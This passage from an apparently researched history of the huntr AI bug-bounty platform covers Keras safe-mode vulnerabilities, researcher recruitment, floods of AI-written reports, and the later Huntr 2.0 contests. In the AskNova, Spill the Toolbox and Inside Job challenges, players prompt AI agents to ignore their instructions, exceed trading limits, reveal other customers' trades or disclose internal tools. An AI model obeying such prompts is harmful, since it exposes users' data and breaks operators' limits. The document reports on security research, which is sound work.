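The approved packages produced at least three more flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that a model could call one of Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off, then load a second model containing stored code. This became CVE-2025-9906, which GitLab lists as fixed in 3.11.0. That same version introduced another flaw, according to HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025). A Keras layer that wraps a PyTorch component stored that component as a pickle inside the configuration file. Keras loaded the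 pickle without restrictions, even in safe mode, which brought the field's oldest flaw into a format meant to avoid it. The flaw affected versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2.

The third, CVE-2026-1462, involved a layer that runs a model saved in TensorFlow's own format. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) explains that Keras 3.13.0 read that model's location from the file and loaded the model without checking it, again despite safe mode. The attacker's code ran when the victim used the model to make predictions, so a test that only loaded the file could miss it. huntr assigned the CVE number, which suggests that the flaw was reported through its platform. University researchers and a security company reported the other two.

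huntr was right about older formats as well. When a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning. Google's security team declined to fix this, telling Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras maintainers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2025-9905, and version 3.11.3 fixed it. Google's position is hard to defend for a setting with that name, which is on by default and which the Keras documentation presents as protection against code execution.

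Corgea described a different kind of mistake in July 2026. CVE-2026-12481 affected programs that rebuilt or copied individual layers without going through the usual loading function. If nobody had turned safe mode on or off, Keras treated it as off and accepted stored code. Version 3.15.0 treats it as on unless someone has turned it off. Corgea confirmed the flaw only in 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, but the faulty line was already in version 3.10.0. huntr's guide had quoted it from that version to explain how safe mode protected users.

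## 2024 to 2026: recruiting researchers and closing the open-source programme

The Keras guide showed readers where to look for flaws, but huntr also needed them to keep coming back, even though they might wait weeks to learn that somebody else had reported the same flaw first. Protect AI employed a community manager, Madison Vorbrich, who told the MLSecOps Podcast that the job included "getting hunters in the spotlight". huntr ranked researchers on quarterly and all-time leaderboards, offered help on the chat service Discord, and interviewed successful members for its blog.

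### One project at a time

In *Unlocking Bug Bounty Success*, McInerney advised readers to choose one project and learn it thoroughly. He suggested picturing its code as a heat map, with flaws most likely in uploads and downloads, logins and, in languages such as C, memory management, and spending most of their time on those areas. His example was MLflow, where concentrating on file handling had worked well.

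Tools could help to draw the map. Snyk scans source code and flags lines that look dangerous, while Burp Suite is a proxy like the one Protect AI's researchers had used on MLflow. McInerney also suggested asking a language model for ways round a security check. On the podcast he warned that 99% of what Snyk found was "just warnings", and that many people had relied on them to report flaws that did not exist. A cluster of warnings was a reason to read that part of the code, but researchers had to make the attack work before reporting it.

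huntr suited this method because its targets were open source. On many other programmes a researcher sees only how a closed product responds, but here they could look up the code behind a strange response and then try an attack on their own copy. Salvati's Docker tutorial helped with the copy, because a researcher can start a particular version in a container, break it and throw it away.

A flaw may also depend on how someone starts the program. Protect AI described a flaw in Triton, a server that runs trained models, that appeared when an engineer turned on an option to change models without a restart. huntr's guidelines therefore asked researchers to state their exact software setup, including any extra options.

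McInerney presented model files as the next step. He told readers to find the code that reads a file's header, set the numbers in the header to zero or their maximum values, and run a fuzzer. A fuzzer is a program that feeds in many altered files and watches for crashes. He said newcomers could do this, but it requires knowledge of memory management that a web tester may never have needed.

### What the newcomers already knew

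Arun Krishnan, known as winters0x64, was a 20-year-old computer science student in Kerala, India. He had learned to program among people who wrote cheats for an online game, then spent about two years in hacking competitions, where players attack deliberately flawed software. huntr's *Spotlight on winters0x64* recounts how an older student found a flaw in AnythingLLM, an application for working with language models, and told him there were probably more. Krishnan read the source code and recognised a server-side request forgery, a type of flaw he had often seen in competitions.

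Two weeks after he reported it, he learned that it was a duplicate. His next few reports were also duplicates. He eventually found many valid flaws, but he had "no luck" with model files.

Phung Van Tai, or taiphung217, had graduated top of his class in information security in Vietnam and worked as a security engineer. huntr's *Spotlight on taiphung217* calls him a newcomer who reached first place on the quarterly leaderboard in five months. He was new to AI targets, but he had known of huntr since 2023 and already reported flaws elsewhere. He liked to take a published flaw and search the same project for similar mistakes. Before attacking MLflow, he studied reports by zpbrent and two other leading researchers. He then found a path traversal flaw in three days and turned it into code execution in two more.

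Tai had not found an MFV either, although he was trying. huntr still ended his interview by telling anyone who wanted to follow his path to read its model-file guide.

Mo Nadeem, a security researcher who used the name mnqazi, came to huntr before it specialised in AI, to publish his first CVE. huntr's *Spotlight on mnqazi* describes a flaw he found in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for ChatGPT and other models. When a user downloaded a saved conversation, the browser put the username into the file's address. Anyone who changed that username could read another person's chats, because the server did not check that the requested file belonged to the logged-in account.

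All three knew how to attack software before they turned to machine learning. Tai credited other researchers' reports, Krishnan credited an older student, and Nadeem credited McInerney's answers. None of them mentioned a guide. Three people are a small sample, and huntr chose them because they had succeeded, so it would not have invited someone who gave up after a run of duplicates like Krishnan's.

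### Members and reports

Reported membership grew more slowly after May 2024, when Protect AI claimed 15,000 members. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, a product documentation page written after the 2025 purchase, gives more than 16,000. On these figures, huntr gained only about 1,000 members in more than a year, while it was promoting model files, though the later figure may have been out of date.

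Anyone with an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, could join, so the membership totals do not measure how many people were active researchers, let alone trained ones. One of Protect AI's monthly reports on the community's discoveries lists eight flaws, five of them in MLflow. Researchers may have looked there because they were following the company's write-ups, but MLflow was also popular and had already proved easy to break.

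Ayala and Garcia studied reports instead of members. They used a program to copy up to 100 of the most recent reports for each AI project from huntr's public pages, covering 30 September 2023 to 25 February 2025. For comparison, they collected reports on other software from September 2021 to September 2023. They included reports that reviewers had rejected or marked as spam. They do not say how many of the 6,427 reports concerned AI.

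About 72% of the AI flaws were of high or critical severity, compared with about 25% of the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded in 2022. This partly reflects huntr's guidelines, which warned that it would probably mark many minor problems as informational. AI reports also took longer to review than the 4,033 bounty reports in an earlier study, Ayala, Tung and Garcia's *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025).

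The AI reports were newer, so maintainers had probably had less time to write fixes. This may help to explain why 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed, against 0.3% for other software. Taking only the latest 100 reports from each project would make the reports from the busiest projects newer still.

The study cannot show whether huntr's teaching worked, because it does not identify which researchers had read a guide or were new to machine learning, or follow anyone from a first report to later ones. Bounties also rose when the teaching began, so higher pay alone could have attracted better researchers. A proper test would track individual accounts and check whether people who had read the guides submitted more valid reports than similar people who had not.

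### Reports written with AI

Protect AI also built Vulnhuntr, a tool that automates part of McInerney's method. It gives a language model the code that receives a user's input. The model can then retrieve more of the program's code until it has traced where the input goes and checked whether anything makes it safe. In *AI Security*, another episode of the MLSecOps Podcast, McInerney and Salvati discussed using Vulnhuntr with models such as Claude to find previously unknown flaws.

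A language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, and if the researcher doesn't check the report, the maintainer has to. The guidelines asked members not to overwhelm maintainers, many of whom were volunteers working alone or in small teams. Huntr paid maintainers for patches but not for the time they spent rejecting bad reports.

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, eventually stopped accepting reports from huntr. Its notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, says that the number of reports "exploded and the quality imploded". Most of the reports Apache received now involved language models, but those from huntr seemed especially sloppy. Apache had only ever looked at huntr's reports as a courtesy, because they bypassed its own reporting process. huntr also gave Apache no good way to manage the reports automatically.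 Apache told huntr it was stopping and got no answer.

Researchers could still report flaws to Apache directly, without a bounty, although huntr's ban on contacting maintainers through other channels discouraged this.

Apache offered two possible explanations for the flood of reports: the spread of language-model tools and the closure of other bounty programmes. One of these programmes, for the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

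Larger companies had similar trouble. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme that July. By early October, Google had stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, according to *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (Arntz, 2026).

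The problems at GitHub and Google suggest that huntr would have had a flood of reports even without its guides. huntr's page for Hugging Face's Transformers library shows four reports from April and May 2026, about pickle, an archive slip, GGUF and server-side request forgery. One was a duplicate and the other three were "self closed". huntr's guides and write-ups had covered all four subjects, but these are common kinds of flaw that a language model could suggest without help from huntr, and the page does not show who or what wrote the reports.

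huntr gave different reasons for closing its open-source programme. *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, its announcement of the change, complains of slow triage, duplicates, arguments over severity and too much paperwork. huntr's FAQ adds that the change would relieve maintainers of the burden of checking reports. Neither mentions AI-written reports, though they would have made most of these problems worse.

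### Palo Alto Networks and the new huntr

Palo Alto Networks bought huntr in July 2025 and used members' findings commercially in Prisma AIRS, its security product for AI. The company says the findings help the product recognise dangerous model files, including many that never appear in the National Vulnerability Database. It scans public models on Hugging Face, publishes the results, and lets customers scan their private models on their own machines. huntr's FAQ says the community would also help strengthen the product's defences.

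The new version, Huntr 2.0, opened on 12 June 2026 with contests to manipulate AI agents, language models that can use tools and take actions. huntr stopped accepting open-source reports on 30 June and said it would lock the old programme on 31 July. If it had not finished processing a report by then, it would keep the report private and pay nothing for it. huntr might therefore never publish some findings that researchers had agreed to keep private until it did.

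The first challenge featured AskNova, a simulated stock-trading agent. Players had $900 in cash and could spend up to $1,800 on shares priced at $270, enough for six shares but not seven. Under the rules of *Hack AskNova* (2026), players had to talk the agent into exceeding the limit, selling shares they did not own, or revealing another customer's trades. Prizes totalled $15,000, some for the first person to meet each objective and others for whoever did it with the fewest tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

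The last objective, like Nadeem's discovery in ChuanhuChatGPT, involves reading another user's records. Nadeem found his flaw by noticing a missing check in the code, while an AskNova player had no code to read and had to write a prompt that would make the agent ignore its instructions. In a real trading service, ordinary software should enforce these limits whatever the agent asks for, so a successful prompt would also point to a flaw in the design around the model.

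Players had to type every attack by hand, and huntr banned scripts, scanners and fuzzers, including some of the tools McInerney had recommended. Players didn't have to install software, write a patch or persuade a maintainer. Patience and a habit of testing odd cases would still help an experienced bug hunter. But the new contests expected players to attack software without seeing its code, and Krishnan had joined huntr partly because other platforms expected that of him.

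The change also reversed McInerney's advice. He had said on the podcast in 2024 that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM" and that attackers were more likely to get in through the web software around a model. That was reasonable when most chatbots only produced text. An attacker has more to gain from misleading the model behind an agent that can trade shares or search a company's files.

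The new contests are harder to learn from. Under the old programme huntr published reports, and Tai used them to find new flaws. Members still sign over the rights to their work, now to Palo Alto Networks, and huntr's *Participation Terms* forbid them to disclose it to anyone else. On its new front page, huntr promised posts about recent attacks to help players prepare, but in late August 2026 the newest post on its blog was the launch announcement.

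### After the closure

The challenges continued through the summer with an unpaid practice round, *Spill the Toolbox* (2026), which ran during Black Hat and ended on 7 August. Players had to make a shop's AI assistant reveal the names and settings of its seven internal tools. *Inside Job* (2026) reused that task, added two new ones and offered another $15,000 in prizes. It ran until 14 September and paid up to 30 people on one of its leaderboards, where objectives were worth more if fewer players had solved them.

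The model-file programme continued after the open-source programme closed, but huntr became less definite about its future. In June, huntr wrote in its FAQ that the programme was "sticking around", and promised ample notice of any change and a decision on every pending report. By 25 August, huntr had removed both promises and changed the wording to "staying put whilst we see the results of the launch". The programme was still accepting reports then, and huntr still planned to turn it into a contest eventually.

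huntr advised maintainers to move to another service, such as GitHub's security advisories. curl had tried taking security reports on GitHub when it ended its bounty, and went back to HackerOne on 1 March. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026).

huntr promised access to old open-source reports until 30 August 2026 and would not guarantee it after the end of October, so it urged researchers and maintainers to save copies. It had given a similar warning in 2023 to projects that no longer fitted its focus on AI. It is unclear whether the reports remained available after October. Their loss would matter beyond huntr because some may be the only detailed public explanation of a flaw. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database.
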